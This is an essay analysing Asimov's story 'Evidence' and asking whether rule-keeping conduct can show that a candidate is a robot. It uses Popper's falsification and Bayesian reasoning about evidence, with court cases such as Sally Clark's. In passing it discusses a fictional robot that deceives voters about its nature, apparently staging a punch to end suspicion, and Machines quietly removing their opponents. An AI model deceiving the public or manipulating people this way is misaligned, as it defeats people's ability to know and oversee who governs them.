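# Asimov's "Evidence": can good conduct tell a law-bound robot from a good person?

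## The story and the Three Laws

"Evidence" is a short story by Isaac Asimov about Stephen Byerley, a candidate for mayor whose opponent accuses him of being a robot. Every robot in Asimov's future has a brain that makes it incapable of certain acts, above all harming people, so both sides watch Byerley's conduct for signs that he is or isn't a robot. Susan Calvin, the expert they consult, warns them that such a robot behaves much as a very decent person would. The story first appeared in the September 1946 issue of the magazine *Astounding*. Four years later, Asimov placed it near the end of *I, Robot*, a fictional history of robots, and added a last page that was not in the magazine version.

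### Robots and their Laws

Asimov's robots can reason, follow orders and, in the later models, talk. These abilities come from the positronic brain, a fictional device that Asimov describes as a spongy globe of platinum and iridium about the size of a human brain. Its inventor, Lawrence Robertson, founded U.S. Robots and Mechanical Men, the only firm in the Solar System that makes positronic robots. The firm's designers work out each brain on paper first, so that they can predict how it will respond to a given stimulus. Calvin learned to do this as a student, and she works at U.S. Robots as a robopsychologist, explaining and predicting what robots do.

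She reasons mainly from the Three Laws of Robotics, which the characters in "Evidence" more often call the Rules. In Astounding she recites them from the first page of a "Handbook of Robotics":

1. A robot "may not harm, nor, by inaction, cause to be harmed, any human being."
2. A robot "must obey all orders given it by authorized personnel", unless an order would break Rule One.
3. A robot "must preserve its own safety", so long as this conflicts with neither of the Rules above.

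The order of the Rules matters. A robot must refuse an order to hurt a bystander but obey an order to walk into a fire. Rule One also forbids a robot to stand by while a person comes to harm. In the 1950 version of the scene, Calvin still recites the Rules, but the text omits their wording because readers of the book have already met it in an earlier story, "Runaround". People usually quote the "Runaround" wording, which requires a robot to obey human beings generally and doesn't mention authorized personnel.

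Nobody in the story doubts that the Laws hold. Calvin tells Byerley's accuser that a positronic brain "cannot be constructed without them". In "Robbie", the first story of the book, a father reassures his wife about their daughter's robot nursemaid by saying that a robot would stop working long before enough could go wrong to alter the First Law. So if Byerley is a robot, he has a positronic brain and is bound by the Laws.

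The public is uneasy about robots. Asimov's Calvin recalls that labour unions objected to competition from robots, and that some religious groups objected for their own reasons. Then, in 2002, U.S. Robots produced a mobile robot that could speak. Between 2003 and 2007 most governments banned robots on Earth except for scientific research, and the company survived by finding work for its machines off the planet, beginning with the mines on Mercury. By 2032, when Byerley first enters public office, strict rules forbid the use of robots on any inhabited world. The company leases its robots and never sells them, so it is responsible for whatever each of them does, and would be responsible for a robot serving as mayor.

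### The plot

Francis Quinn manages political campaigns but never runs for office himself. He has decided that Byerley, a district attorney known for reform, must not become mayor. His investigators have found little he can use in Byerley's past, which includes a quiet life in a small town, college, a wife who died young, a car accident and a slow recovery, law school, and then the city. Quinn is more interested in the fact that nobody has ever seen Byerley eat, drink or sleep. He takes this to Alfred Lanning, an elderly roboticist at U.S. Robots, and tells him that Byerley is a robot.

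Lanning calls the idea impossible. He says the company has never made a robot that looks like a man, and can prove it. Quinn asks what happens to the brains of robots that wear out. U.S. Robots reuses or destroys them, but Quinn suggests that one might have been missed, and that someone might have had a body waiting for it. He needs only to frighten Lanning, not convince him. If the charge becomes public, people may suspect the company of planting a likeable robot in politics so that it can later sell them robot butlers. Lanning agrees to look into it.

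Lanning visits Byerley with Calvin. Byerley looks healthy, good-humoured and about forty, the age on his birth certificate, and he laughs until he gasps. Lanning asks only that he eat a meal in a restaurant, before witnesses and a camera. Byerley declines. He says that he sleeps little and has never liked eating in company, and that he may well eat even if no one has seen him do it. Then he guesses that Calvin has food in her purse. She has an apple, and he bites into it and swallows. Lanning is briefly relieved, but Calvin says this proves nothing, because a builder careful enough to get the skin, the irises and the bones of the hand right would probably also have made the robot able to eat. Byerley intends to let Quinn go ahead, and tells Lanning that publicity works both ways.

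That evening Byerley goes home to John, a man in a wheelchair whose face is half scar tissue and whose voice is a hoarse whisper. He carries John out to the garden, though John could have gone in his wheelchair, and calls him the brilliant one in the family. The scene ends as Byerley starts to explain an idea that he may need John's help with. Byerley describes John to outsiders as his old teacher, a former lawyer who now does minor research in biophysics under a government licence.

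Quinn wants proof that Byerley is a robot. Calvin tells him he can get it physically, by dissecting or X-raying Byerley, or psychologically, by studying whether Byerley keeps the Rules, though she warns that good behaviour can never prove it. Quinn then asks how hard it would be to make a robot that could pass for human. Lanning reluctantly admits that U.S. Robots has experimentally grown human flesh and skin over a silicone skeleton, without a positronic brain, and that the result would pass any external examination. He thinks making such a robot would take two months, given a brain and all the equipment.

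The accusation becomes public a week before the convention that is to nominate Byerley. At first people laugh, but they grow uncertain. The delegates nominate him anyway, without enthusiasm, because they have no substitute. The next day a newspaper prints the gist of a long interview with Calvin, which rouses the Fundamentalists, a loose body of people who have never adapted to the atomic age and who detest robots in particular. U.S. Robots fills its plants with armed guards, police surround Byerley's house, and the accusation becomes the only issue in the campaign.

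An official, Harroway, arrives with a court order to search the house for robots. He returns ten minutes later, embarrassed, because his real instructions are to search Byerley with an X-ray unit. Byerley objects that the order covers only the dwelling, the garage and the grounds. Harroway protests that a robot has no Right of Privacy. Byerley argues that the court has already recognised him as human, because the order describes the dwelling as "belonging to" Stephen Byerley and a robot cannot own property. Harroway leaves. He has X-rayed Byerley without permission, using a small camera in his pocket, but the photograph comes out overexposed.

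Quinn calls Byerley by visorphone, a telephone with a screen, to say he knows that the photograph was spoiled because Byerley is wearing a shield against the rays. Byerley does not deny it. He says he refuses to be X-rayed because he wants to maintain his rights on principle, as he would maintain other people's if they elected him. Quinn has also noticed that John was missing on the day of the search. His theory is that John is the real Stephen Byerley, crippled in the car accident, and that the man on the screen is a robot John made. Byerley answers that John, his teacher, has been resting in the country for two months and that no court will issue a warrant to search a sick man's retreat without just cause. Quinn tells him that he could easily disprove the charge by breaking one of the Three Laws, and that the voters have noticed he does not try. Byerley replies that people say he is a robot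 but nobody has proved it.

A week before the election, Byerley brings John back to the city and asks whether his part went well. John says it went well enough. Byerley tells him to watch the broadcast the next day.

Byerley gives a broadcast speech from a balcony to some fifty thousand people, most of them hostile. His campaign manager, Lenton, has begged him to send a recording instead and expects the crowd to stone him. Hardly anyone can hear the speech over the howling. A thin man in clothes too short for him pushes through to the front. Byerley waves away the policeman chasing the man and has a guard bring him up.

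The man sticks out his chin and dares Byerley to prove he is no robot by hitting him. Byerley says he has no reason to. The man laughs and calls him a monster, a make-believe man who cannot do it. Byerley then punches him on the chin and knocks him down. He apologizes, tells his people to make the man comfortable and says he wants to speak to him later. Calvin, who has been watching, drives off at once, telling the only reporter quick enough to run after her, "He's human." Byerley goes on to win the election.

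Calvin and Byerley meet once more, past midnight, a week before he takes the oath. She observes that he does not look tired. He says he may stay up for a while and asks her not to tell Quinn. When she asks about the blow, he admits that it was no accident and that his own men had been spreading the rumour that he could not hit anyone. Calvin says she is sorry it turned out this way. She likes robots considerably better than people, and she thinks a robot would make the best possible civil executive because it would be incapable of tyranny or corruption. She adds that it would leave after a decent term, even if it were immortal, because letting people learn that a robot had ruled them would hurt them.

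Calvin then points out that Quinn overlooked the whereabouts of the broken man in his theory, who spent the three months before the election in the country for some mysterious reason and returned in time for the speech. If he had built one robot, she suggests, he could build another, and the second would be much simpler to make. At the door she adds that a robot may strike a human being without breaking the First Law only "When the human to be struck is merely another robot." She hopes to vote for Byerley in five years for the higher office of Co-ordinator. He chuckles and calls that somewhat far-fetched.

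### Publication and the two endings

"Evidence" was the only story Asimov wrote during his service in the United States Army, which lasted from November 1945 to July 1946. He began it in January 1946 at Camp Lee, Virginia, and finished it in April in Honolulu, where he was waiting to go to Operation Crossroads, the American atomic tests in the Pacific. John W. Campbell, the editor of Astounding, bought it the same month and published it in September. The premise was printed under the title, that a robot claiming to be a man would have a man's rights of privacy until somebody proved otherwise. Orson Welles paid $250 for the film rights but never made the film.

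The magazine version ends as the door closes behind Calvin. It includes her remark about striking another robot and Byerley's chuckle, but nobody reports what became of him afterwards, and Calvin never says outright what she believes he was. Most of the other differences from the book are small changes to the imagined world. For instance, Byerley appeals to his rights under the "World Articles" in the magazine. These became the "Regional Articles" because in the book the nations of Earth have merged into Regions.

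The longer ending dates from 1950, when Gnome Press published *I, Robot* in a first printing of 5,000 copies. To join nine separate stories into one history, Asimov wrote linking passages in which Calvin, now seventy-five and retiring, talks to a young journalist. She introduces Byerley with sorrow in her voice as a man who died last year, or who at least "arranged to die", because he knew that people needed him no longer. After she has told the story the journalist asks, in a sort of horror, whether it is true. "All of it," she says. He concludes that the great Byerley was simply a robot, and she will not quite let him have that:

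"Oh, there's no way of ever finding out. I think he was."

But when Byerley decided to die, she says, he had himself atomized, so there will never be any legal proof. She asks what difference it would make, and tells the journalist that he shares an unreasoning prejudice against robots. She thinks Byerley was a very good mayor. Five years later he did become Regional Co-ordinator, and in 2044 the first World Co-ordinator. The book's last story, "The Evitable Conflict", is set in 2052, when he is completing his second term and asks Calvin for advice about the calculating machines that by then manage the world's economy.

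"Evidence" has since appeared in two more Asimov collections, *The Complete Robot* (1982) and *Robot Visions* (1990). *The Complete Robot* omits the conversations with the journalist, so the story ends there as it did in the magazine in 1946, with Byerley chuckling after Calvin has left.

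## Calvin's view: keeping the Laws proves nothing

When Quinn comes to Lanning's office for proof that Byerley is a robot, Calvin tells him that the Rules are a one-way test. If Byerley breaks any of them, he is not a robot, but if he keeps them all, "it proves nothing one way or the other." Quinn protests that she can then never prove Byerley a robot. She replies that she may be able to prove him not a robot, and when Quinn says that this isn't the proof he wants, she tells him that he will have "such proof as exists".

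### The argument

Calvin gives her reasons in conversation, and one of the premises comes from Quinn. Written out, the argument is this:

1. Every positronic robot keeps the three Rules, because nobody can build a positronic brain without them.
2. If Byerley is a robot, he is a positronic robot.
3. So if Byerley breaks a Rule, he is not a robot.
4. A very good human being also keeps the Rules.
5. So if Byerley keeps the Rules, he may be a robot or he may be a very good human being.
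6. Therefore Byerley's conduct might prove that he is not a robot, but it can never prove that he is one.

Quinn supplied the second premise, because he wanted to hold U.S. Robots responsible.

The claim about robots must hold without exception, since if even one positronic robot could break a Rule, Byerley might be that robot. The claim about good people needs much less support. Calvin only has to show that a human being could have lived as Byerley has for as long as Quinn's investigators have watched him, even if such people are rare.

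Her conclusion also needs a premise that the numbered steps leave out, that robots never behave in a way that would be strange in a decent person. If the Rules sometimes made a robot do something no human being would do, Byerley's conduct could give him away, even though merely keeping the Rules could not. Calvin says something close to this premise later in the scene, when she tells Quinn that "you just can't differentiate between a robot and the very best of humans." Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, takes this as the point of "Evidence": Byerley's opponent cannot prove the charge from behaviour alone, because the Laws make any robot act essentially like a good human being. This is a stronger claim than that good people keep the Rules, and it would fail if the Laws and decency ever required different acts.

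Eating an apple proves nothing, because a builder can fit a robot with a device for swallowing food. On Calvin's account, however, a builder cannot leave out the Rules, so no robot can be made able to hit a person, and hitting someone would show that the attacker is not a robot.

Calvin overstates her case at the start. She tells Quinn that there are "only two ways of definitely proving Byerley to be a robot", but a few sentences later she withdraws one of them, the study of his behaviour. That leaves only looking inside him, which she says would be Quinn's problem to arrange.

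### How the Rules match human duties

Calvin argues that a good person keeps the Rules, since each Rule has a counterpart among ordinary human duties. She starts with Rule Three, self-protection, which corresponds to the instinct of self-preservation. Rule Two, obedience, corresponds to deference to "proper authority". She says a good person listens to his doctor, his boss, his government, his psychiatrist and his fellow man, obeys laws, follows rules and conforms to custom. Rule One corresponds to loving others as oneself, protecting one's fellow man and risking one's life to save another.

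The ranking of the Rules also partly applies to people. Calvin says good people obey even when it interferes with their comfort or safety, which puts Rule Two above Rule Three. They also risk their lives for others, which puts Rule One above Rule Three. She offers no human counterpart for ranking Rule One above Rule Two, which requires a robot to disobey an order to do harm. The gap is easy to fill, since most people would expect a decent person to refuse such an order too, but deference to bosses and governments has its worst record when the order is to do harm.

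Calvin's phrase "proper authority" suits the magazine version of the story, in which a robot obeys "authorized personnel". It suits the better-known wording less well, because there a robot obeys human beings in general, and few people think that a good man must do whatever anybody tells him. Clarke says that the Second Law makes robots the slaves of humans. Calvin's list of authorities does end with "his fellow man", but she speaks only of listening to him, which is much less than obeying him.

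Calvin hedges nearly every line of this argument. She twice says "every 'good' human being", and drops the quotation marks around "good" only when she concludes that Byerley may be "a very good man". People are "supposed to" have the instinct of self-preservation, "supposed to" defer to authority and "supposed to" love others. She says the Rules are the guiding principles of "a good many of the world's ethical systems", not all of them. The hedges distance her somewhat from the conventional picture of goodness she is reciting, but they don't weaken her argument, which needs only one sort of good person who keeps the Rules. It would still hold if an opponent produced an admirable person who defied custom, or a moral tradition that puts no value on obedience.

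Calvin's view would fail if the Rules described an ideal that no human ever reaches, because anyone who really kept them would then have to be a robot. In a master's thesis in the study of religion, Googe (2017) observes that people who study religion often treat ethics as a set of ideals that humans will almost never achieve. Googe argues that Asimov instead turned a popular idea of correct conduct into a practical code, based on behaviour, for humans and robots alike. If that is right, Calvin's very good man is rare but quite possible, since he mostly has to avoid hurting people, go along with legitimate demands and help in an emergency.

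### Why a breach counts and compliance does not

Checking whether Byerley keeps the Laws could clear him of being a robot, but it could not prove that he is one. If every bus in a town is red, a green vehicle there is not a bus, but a red one may be a bus, a fire engine or a car, and you can't tell which by looking more closely at the paint.

Let R stand for "Byerley is a robot" and K for "Byerley keeps the Rules". The claim about positronic brains gives R → K, "if R, then K". Together with not-K, this implies not-R, by *modus tollens*. Inferring R from R → K and K is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because those premises imply nothing about R. Quinn would need the converse, K → R, which says that anyone who keeps the Rules is a robot. Calvin's very good man is a counterexample, since he keeps the Rules and is human.

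The philosopher of science Karl Popper built an account of science on the same asymmetry in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He argues that however many white swans people have seen, they are not justified in concluding that all swans are white, while one swan of another colour is enough to contradict it. Reports of particular observations can refute a universal statement of this kind, by an ordinary *modus tollens*, but can never establish it. Popper therefore calls such statements "unilaterally decidable". He says that passing a test supports a theory only for the time being, and that no number of passed tests makes it true or even probable.

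The charge that Byerley is a positronic robot predicts that he will keep the Rules on every occasion. One lapse would contradict it, but a clean record up to today leaves open what he will do tomorrow. Byerley makes a similar point about food when he parodies Lanning's reasoning: "I have not been observed to eat, therefore, I never eat". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example that failing to see a unicorn in one place doesn't show that there are none elsewhere.

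But Calvin's difficulty goes beyond Popper's. If an observer followed Byerley from birth to death and never saw him break a Rule, the universal statement "Byerley always keeps the Rules" would be known to be true, yet he could still be either a robot or a very good man. Quinn's investigators have seen only part of Byerley's conduct. More watching would show them more of it, but even a complete record would fit both explanations.

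Even if Byerley never hits anyone, it doesn't follow that he can't. The thin man at the speech treats these as the same when he shouts "You can't hit me. You won't hit me." A robot keeps Rule One because its brain allows nothing else, while a gentle man keeps it because he chooses to, or because nobody has provoked him enough. An observer would see only that neither has ever hit anyone.

### The prosecutor and the madman

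Lanning would be glad to learn that Byerley is human, and he thinks he has found a breach of Rule One in Byerley's career. A district attorney prosecutes people, and some of them go to prison or die, which Lanning calls a strange occupation for a robot. His objection relies on the part of Calvin's test that works, which is that breaking a Law proves someone is not a robot. A robot may not harm anyone and a prosecutor brings harm to people, so if Lanning is right, Byerley is not a robot and Quinn has no case.

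Quinn answers first, pointing out that Byerley boasts of never having prosecuted an innocent man and has left scores of people untried because the evidence did not satisfy him, even though he could probably have persuaded a jury. Lanning sees that this is no answer, because the Rules make no allowance for guilt. A robot may not judge whether somebody deserves death, and it may not harm a human being, "variety skunk, or variety angel." Clarke quotes this line as evidence that all human beings have equal standing for a robot, then cites a story in which a robot tells a person that it must put that person's safety ahead of someone else's.

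Calvin asks Lanning what a robot would do if it came upon a madman about to set fire to a house with people in it. Lanning agrees that it would stop him. She asks what would happen if the only way to stop him was to kill him, and Lanning has no answer. Calvin says the robot would do its best not to kill the madman. If he died anyway, the robot would need psychotherapy, because it might go mad at the conflict "of having broken Rule One to adhere to Rule One in a higher sense." But she adds that a robot would still have killed a man.

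She then applies the example to Byerley and defends him on two separate grounds. The first is that other people do the harm. Byerley has killed no man himself. He brings out facts, the jury decides on guilt, the judge passes sentence, and the jailer or the executioner carries it out. The second is that the harm protects more people than it hurts. By exposing a person who is dangerous to society, Byerley "protects the greater number and thus adheres to Rule One at maximum potential."

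Calvin's point that other people carry out the execution would not be enough alone. Rule One also forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, so a robot could hardly be free to start proceedings that end in a man's execution. So Calvin also needs her argument that a robot may harm one person to protect a greater number. Without it, Lanning's objection that a law-bound robot could not do Byerley's job would stand.

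Byerley's record as a prosecutor fits Calvin's account well. She has looked into it since Quinn made his accusation, and reports that Byerley has never asked for the death sentence in a closing speech, has spoken in favour of abolishing capital punishment, and gives generously to institutions that study the neurophysiology of criminals. He seems to believe in curing crime more than in punishing it. A robot that had to accept some harm to protect the public would try to keep that harm small, just as the robot at the burning house would try not to kill. A humane prosecutor would do the same. Calvin calls the record significant. When Quinn asks whether it has "a certain odor of roboticity", she says that perhaps it does, and that such actions could come only from a robot or from "a very honorable and decent human being".

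The word "only" is a significant concession. Byerley's conduct has ruled out his being an ordinary ambitious lawyer, a careless one or a cruel one, which leaves fewer alternatives to his being a robot. This proves nothing, as Calvin says, but Quinn can do Byerley plenty of damage with a suspicion.

### What a blow would prove

The madman example also raises a problem for the half of the test that was supposed to be conclusive. Calvin has told Quinn that if Byerley breaks a Rule, he is not a robot, but minutes later she describes a robot killing a man. If that robot broke Rule One, then robots can break Rules, and a breach does not show that Byerley is human. If it kept Rule One "in a higher sense", then harming someone can be a way of keeping the Rule, and seeing Byerley hit a man does not show that he has broken it. Calvin accepts both descriptions when she says that the robot broke the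 Rule in order to adhere to it. Either way, someone who sees Byerley strike a man can conclude that he is human only with the further premise that the blow did not prevent some greater harm.

That premise is open to doubt in the case of the speech. Byerley faced a hostile crowd that the Fundamentalists had helped to assemble, and he had been warned of a stoning. One punch on the chin all but ended the accusation. A robot that foresaw this could have weighed a bruise against a riot and against the loss of a robot mayor. Calvin believes that a robot would make the best civil executive possible and that people would be hurt to learn that one had ruled them, so on her own principles a robot in Byerley's position had something like a First Law reason to throw the punch.

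A defender of Calvin can point out that the punch is very different from the burning house case, where the danger was immediate and the robot had no other way to prevent it. Byerley could have gone on talking or gone indoors, and any benefit from the punch depended on a guess about politics. The robot that killed the madman might also have lost its mind, whereas Byerley apologised and went back to his speech, though a punch is a much smaller injury than a death and presumably a smaller strain. If robots may do harm only when the emergency is as plain as a fire, the punch is still good evidence that Byerley is human, but it is no longer the strict proof that Calvin offered.

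Other stories in *I, Robot* suggest that the emergency need not be so plain. Clarke points to "Robbie", in which the robot nursemaid snatches up the little girl Gloria at full speed and knocks the breath out of her, having judged this less harmful than letting a tractor run her down. He concludes that a robot can be useful to people only if it can judge how far to bend the Laws to keep risk tolerable. In "The Evitable Conflict", set twenty years after the mayoral campaign, Calvin explains to Byerley that the Machines running the world's economy are quietly causing a few of their opponents to lose their positions. A Machine, she says, may do a person no more than slight harm, "and that only to save a greater number." A punch on the chin would seem to fall within that limit.

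These cases make Calvin's parting remark to Byerley look too strict. She tells him that a robot may strike a human being only if the "human" is really another robot. The remark can still be correct if the robot at the burning house did break the First Law. But then her original test fails, because it assumed that no robot could break that law.

Breaches of the other two Rules would prove even less. Quinn tells Byerley that he could easily disprove the charge by breaking one of the Three Laws, but Rule Three gives way to the Rules above it, and Rule Two gives way to Rule One. Byerley puts himself in danger by facing the crowd, and he ignores Lenton's pleas to stay inside. Neither act clears him, since a robot could do both if it thought that people would otherwise come to harm. In the magazine version, a robot could also disregard Lenton because he is not authorized personnel. No higher Rule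 could excuse a breach of Rule One, so the voters' doubts narrow to whether Byerley can hit a man. But Calvin's argument about protecting the greater number allows an excuse within Rule One itself.

Even without the madman, the refutation would rest on an engineering claim, that no positronic brain lacks the Rules. Calvin asserts this on her professional authority, not as a matter of logic, and she works for the only company that could show otherwise. Quinn supposes that a private person somehow got hold of a positronic brain from U.S. Robots. That brain would include the Rules, provided that the company puts them into every brain it makes. But in "Little Lost Robot", which Asimov published six months after "Evidence" but set three years before it, the company has secretly made a few brains with only half of the First Law. These robots still may not harm a human being, so a punch would count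 against Byerley being one of them, but a failure to rescue somebody would not. In the book's chronology, Calvin has therefore already had to hunt for a robot that lacked part of the Rules when she tells Quinn that a positronic brain "cannot be constructed without" them.

Refutations in science are not absolute either. Popper (1959) wrote in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced", because a defender can always call the results unreliable, say that the conflict with the theory is only apparent, or add a hypothesis to explain it away. Popper proposed that scientists should refuse to rescue theories in these ways, because anyone who insists on strict disproof will never learn from experience.

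Calvin's suggestion that the thin man was a second robot is an extra hypothesis of this sort. It protects the claim that Byerley is a robot from the one observation that seemed to refute it. But it is more than an excuse, because it would explain why John spent three months in the country and came back just before the speech, and because an X-ray of the thin man could have tested it. Asimov mentions no such test, and Byerley had told his own people to take the man inside.

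## Quinn's view: suspicion can add up without proof

Quinn never gets proof that Byerley is a robot, and halfway through the campaign he thinks he can win without it. When Byerley tells him over the visorphone that nobody has proven the charge, Quinn answers that the proof is good enough "for the electorate". Calvin's one-way test is only about proof. She tells Quinn that he has circumstantial evidence "with which you can accuse, but not prove". As grounds for suspicion, though, Quinn's evidence is stronger than her phrase "proves nothing" suggests.

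### The circumstantial case

Quinn starts from the claim that no one has ever seen Byerley eat or sleep. His investigators have had a year to see him do either, and he stresses to Lanning that the word is "never", not "rarely". He can add Byerley's spotless record, his refusal to eat in public or be X-rayed, the shield he wears to block X-rays, and the absence of John, who has his own laboratory, on the day of the search.

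Every one of these facts has an innocent explanation. But if Byerley is human, all of those explanations have to be true of one man, who is a shy eater, a light sleeper, unusually scrupulous, stubborn about his rights, and happens to live with a scientist. If he is a robot, one assumption explains all of the facts. This is Quinn's best argument, but the assumption is a very large one. Somebody must have got hold of a positronic brain, which the government supervises as tightly as it can, and built a body around it that deceives everyone.

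Byerley replies that Quinn has turned a few thin observations about his meals and sleep into a sweeping claim. He asks Lanning to imagine a politician who came to him saying that a candidate hardly ever ate with people, had once sat up at night with a book, and had no food in his refrigerator. Lanning, he says, would send for a straitjacket. But the claim "he never sleeps; he never eats" is so shocking that Lanning doesn't notice nobody could prove it. Quinn doesn't need to prove that Byerley never eats, though. A year of watching without seeing a single meal is more likely if Byerley doesn't eat than if he does, so it is evidence that he doesn't.

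Calvin replies that a careful builder would have made the robot able to eat. If so, eating the apple doesn't show that Byerley is human, but Quinn's case is weaker too, which neither of them mentions. A robot that can eat an apple in an office can also order lunch in a restaurant now and then, and a clever one would do so to avoid this suspicion. The better the imitation, the less reason we have to expect it to skip meals. Calvin suggests that the eating gadgets may be "for emergency use only", which would explain why Byerley had not used them before, but this is a guess.

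### Evidence that falls short of proof

An observation proves a claim if it could not have occurred otherwise. It is evidence for the claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. As Calvin argued, Byerley's good conduct doesn't prove that he is a robot. But it is evidence that he is one, because robots almost always keep the Rules and people often don't.

It is a mistake to conclude that something is no evidence because it proves nothing. Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, called this the defense attorney's fallacy, after hearing it from a defence lawyer. Suppose a suspect shares the criminal's blood type, which 1% of people have. In a city of a million, the lawyer says, 10,000 people have that blood type, so the match is irrelevant. But the test has excluded 99% of the city and has not excluded the suspect.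 Queen Mary University of London's *Did the Defendant get it right?* makes the general point that evidence isn't irrelevant just because a great many people still fit it. Someone who dismissed Byerley's record because a good man could have the same record would be making this mistake. Calvin does not make it, since she calls the record "significant".

Quinn's supporters can make the opposite mistake, which Thompson and Schumann named the prosecutor's fallacy. An experienced prosecutor had told one of them that if 10% of people share the criminal's blood type, a suspect who has it is 90% likely to be guilty. By that reasoning, if every lawyer owns a briefcase but only one person in ten does, a man with a briefcase is 90% likely to be a lawyer. He probably isn't one, because non-lawyers far outnumber lawyers. The prosecutor had confused the chance that an innocent man would match with the chance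 that a matching man is innocent. Courts have known about the error for decades, but according to *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025), both sides in trials still commit it.

The wording of evidence affects which error people make. Thompson and Schumann gave 144 students a written account of a robbery in which the suspect's hair matched a hair in the robber's mask. Half read that there was only a 2% chance of a match if the suspect were innocent. The rest read that 2% of people would match, or about 20,000 in a city of a million. In the first group, 16 of 72 students put the probability of guilt at exactly 98%, against 3 of 72 in the second. Six in the first group and 12 in the second did not change their estimate at all, as if the match were irrelevant. The researchers inferred the reasoning from the final numbers, so some of these students may have reasoned differently,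 and about three-quarters of all the students made neither error. Still, a newspaper friendly to Quinn would benefit from printing that hardly any human being could go a year without a witnessed meal, while Byerley's friends would benefit from counting how many such people live in the city.

### A worked example

To combine Quinn's facts properly one needs the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) sets out the rule for using it, a form of Bayes' theorem:

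posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. A ratio above one raises the odds, a ratio below one lowers them, and a ratio of exactly one leaves them unchanged. Byerley must be either a robot or a human, so odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 3 in 4.

The figures below are invented, since Asimov gives none and nobody in the story could measure them. Suppose that Byerley is one of 10,000 men who look and live much as he does, and that one of them is a robot. The prior odds that Byerley is the robot are then 1 to 9,999. Suppose also that a robot would have a spotless record with probability 0.95 (it might have had to do some harm to prevent worse) and a human with probability 0.01. Investigators would fail to see a robot eat or sleep with probability 0.9, and a human with probability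 0.005. A robot would be twice as likely as a human to refuse examination and wear a shield.

| Observation | If a robot | If human | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability he is a robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1 to 9,999 | 0.01% |
| Spotless conduct | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | 95 to 9,999 | about 1% |
| Never seen to eat or sleep | 0.9 | 0.005 | 180 | 17,100 to 9,999 | about 63% |
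| Refusal and shield | | | 2 | 34,200 to 9,999 | about 77% |

About 100 of the 9,999 humans have spotless records, so after the first step the one robot is among about a hundred very good men. Calvin is right to be cautious at this point, because anyone who accused a spotless individual of being a robot would be wrong about 99 times in 100. But hardly any of those hundred men would also go a year without anyone seeing them eat or sleep. After this second step, an average of 0.5 men and 0.9 robots remain.

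None of the three observations alone would make it likely that Byerley is a robot. Starting from the same prior odds, the conduct gives a probability of about 1%, the missing meals not quite 2%, and the refusal with the shield 0.02%. Together they give 77%, because their ratios multiply. But nearly one in four men who fit the whole description would be human, so Quinn still has no proof.

The calculation can also include the apple. If nine in ten robots could eat it, and any human being could, the ratio is 0.9 and the probability that Byerley is a robot drops from 77% to about 75%. Calvin is almost exactly right that it proves nothing, and Lanning was more relieved than he should have been by what he saw.

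### What moves the answer

The most disputable figure is the 1% of people with spotless records. If one person in five lived as Byerley does, the ratio for good conduct would fall from 95 to a little under 5, and the final probability from 77% to about 15%. If half of all people did, the probability would be about 6%. A voter who thinks only one person in a thousand is that good would get 97%. So the worse a voter's opinion of human beings, the more readily he should suspect that a decent person is a robot. Calvin's argument needed only one very good man, but the strength of the suspicion depends on how common such people are.

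The result also depends on which conduct is counted. The crowd gives great weight to the rumour that Byerley has never hit anyone, but many adults go for years without hitting anyone, so this behaviour alone has a ratio not far above one. The 1% figure makes sense only for his whole record, including his restraint as a prosecutor.

The prior matters just as much. Lanning is sure that his company has never made a humanoid robot, and if the right prior is one in a million, the same three observations raise the probability to only about 3%. Quinn tries to raise the prior with his theory about John, which explains how a robot could exist without U.S. Robots having made it. He can fairly claim that a scientist in the house makes this less fantastic, but the detail of the story doesn't make it more likely, since "John built a robot" can't be more probable than "somebody built a robot".

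The case of Sally Clark, an English mother whose two baby sons died, shows the harm of considering how rare the innocent explanation is without considering how rare the guilty one is. A paediatrician testified that the chance of two such natural deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million, and the jury convicted her of murder. An appeal court later reversed the conviction. But mothers very rarely kill two babies either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the chance of that at 1 in 100 million, using rough figures chosen for illustration, which makes natural deaths the more likely explanation. Quinn invites the same one-sided comparison when he dwells on how strange Byerley would be as a man, since Byerley would also be a very strange robot, the only one of his kind.

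Lawyers can sometimes avoid arguing about the prior because any reasonable choice leads to much the same conclusion. In a 1983 Minnesota paternity case, expert evidence put the chance that a random man would match the child's genes at 1 in 1,121. With a prior of only 1%, that gives a probability of about 92% that the man was the father, and any prior above about 0.8% gives at least 90%. The mother's testimony alone would justify a higher prior than that. Quinn can't avoid the argument, because his conclusion is probable with a prior of one in ten thousand but very unlikely with a prior of one in a million, and the voters in the story have no basis for choosing between them.

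#### When the observations are connected

Multiplying the ratios is legitimate only if the observations are independent within each hypothesis. Among human beings, a spotless man must be no more likely than anyone else to keep his meals private or refuse an X-ray. This is hard to believe of Byerley, because a man who lives quietly and keeps to himself has fewer quarrels and fewer dinner companions. If one spotless human in twenty would go unseen at meals, instead of one in two hundred, the ratio for the meals falls from 180 to 18, and the final probability from 77% to about 25%. His refusal of the X-ray may also come from the same character. A prosecutor who has left scores of people untried because the evidence did not satisfy him is likely to demand evidence from his own accusers. If every such man would refuse, the refusal adds no evidence, and the probability drops further, to about 15%.

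Counting one oddity several times would be worse. Quinn lists eating, drinking and sleeping separately, but a single habit of privacy would hide all three. If he had given each its own ratio of 180, the probability would have come out above 99.99%, mostly because he had counted the same evidence three times.

Courts have made this mistake with real people. In 1964 Los Angeles police arrested Janet and Malcolm Collins for a robbery because they resembled the couple witnesses had described. At the trial a mathematician multiplied together the supposed frequencies of a beard, a moustache, blond hair, a ponytail, an interracial couple in a car and a yellow convertible, and got 1 in 12 million. The jury convicted them. The Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction in 1968, pointing out that the multiplication treated the features as independent, although men with beards often have moustaches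 too. The separate frequencies also had no reliable basis, and neither do the invented ones here. The 1 in 73 million in Clark's case came from squaring the chance of a single death, which ignored that a family's genes or surroundings could lead to more than one.

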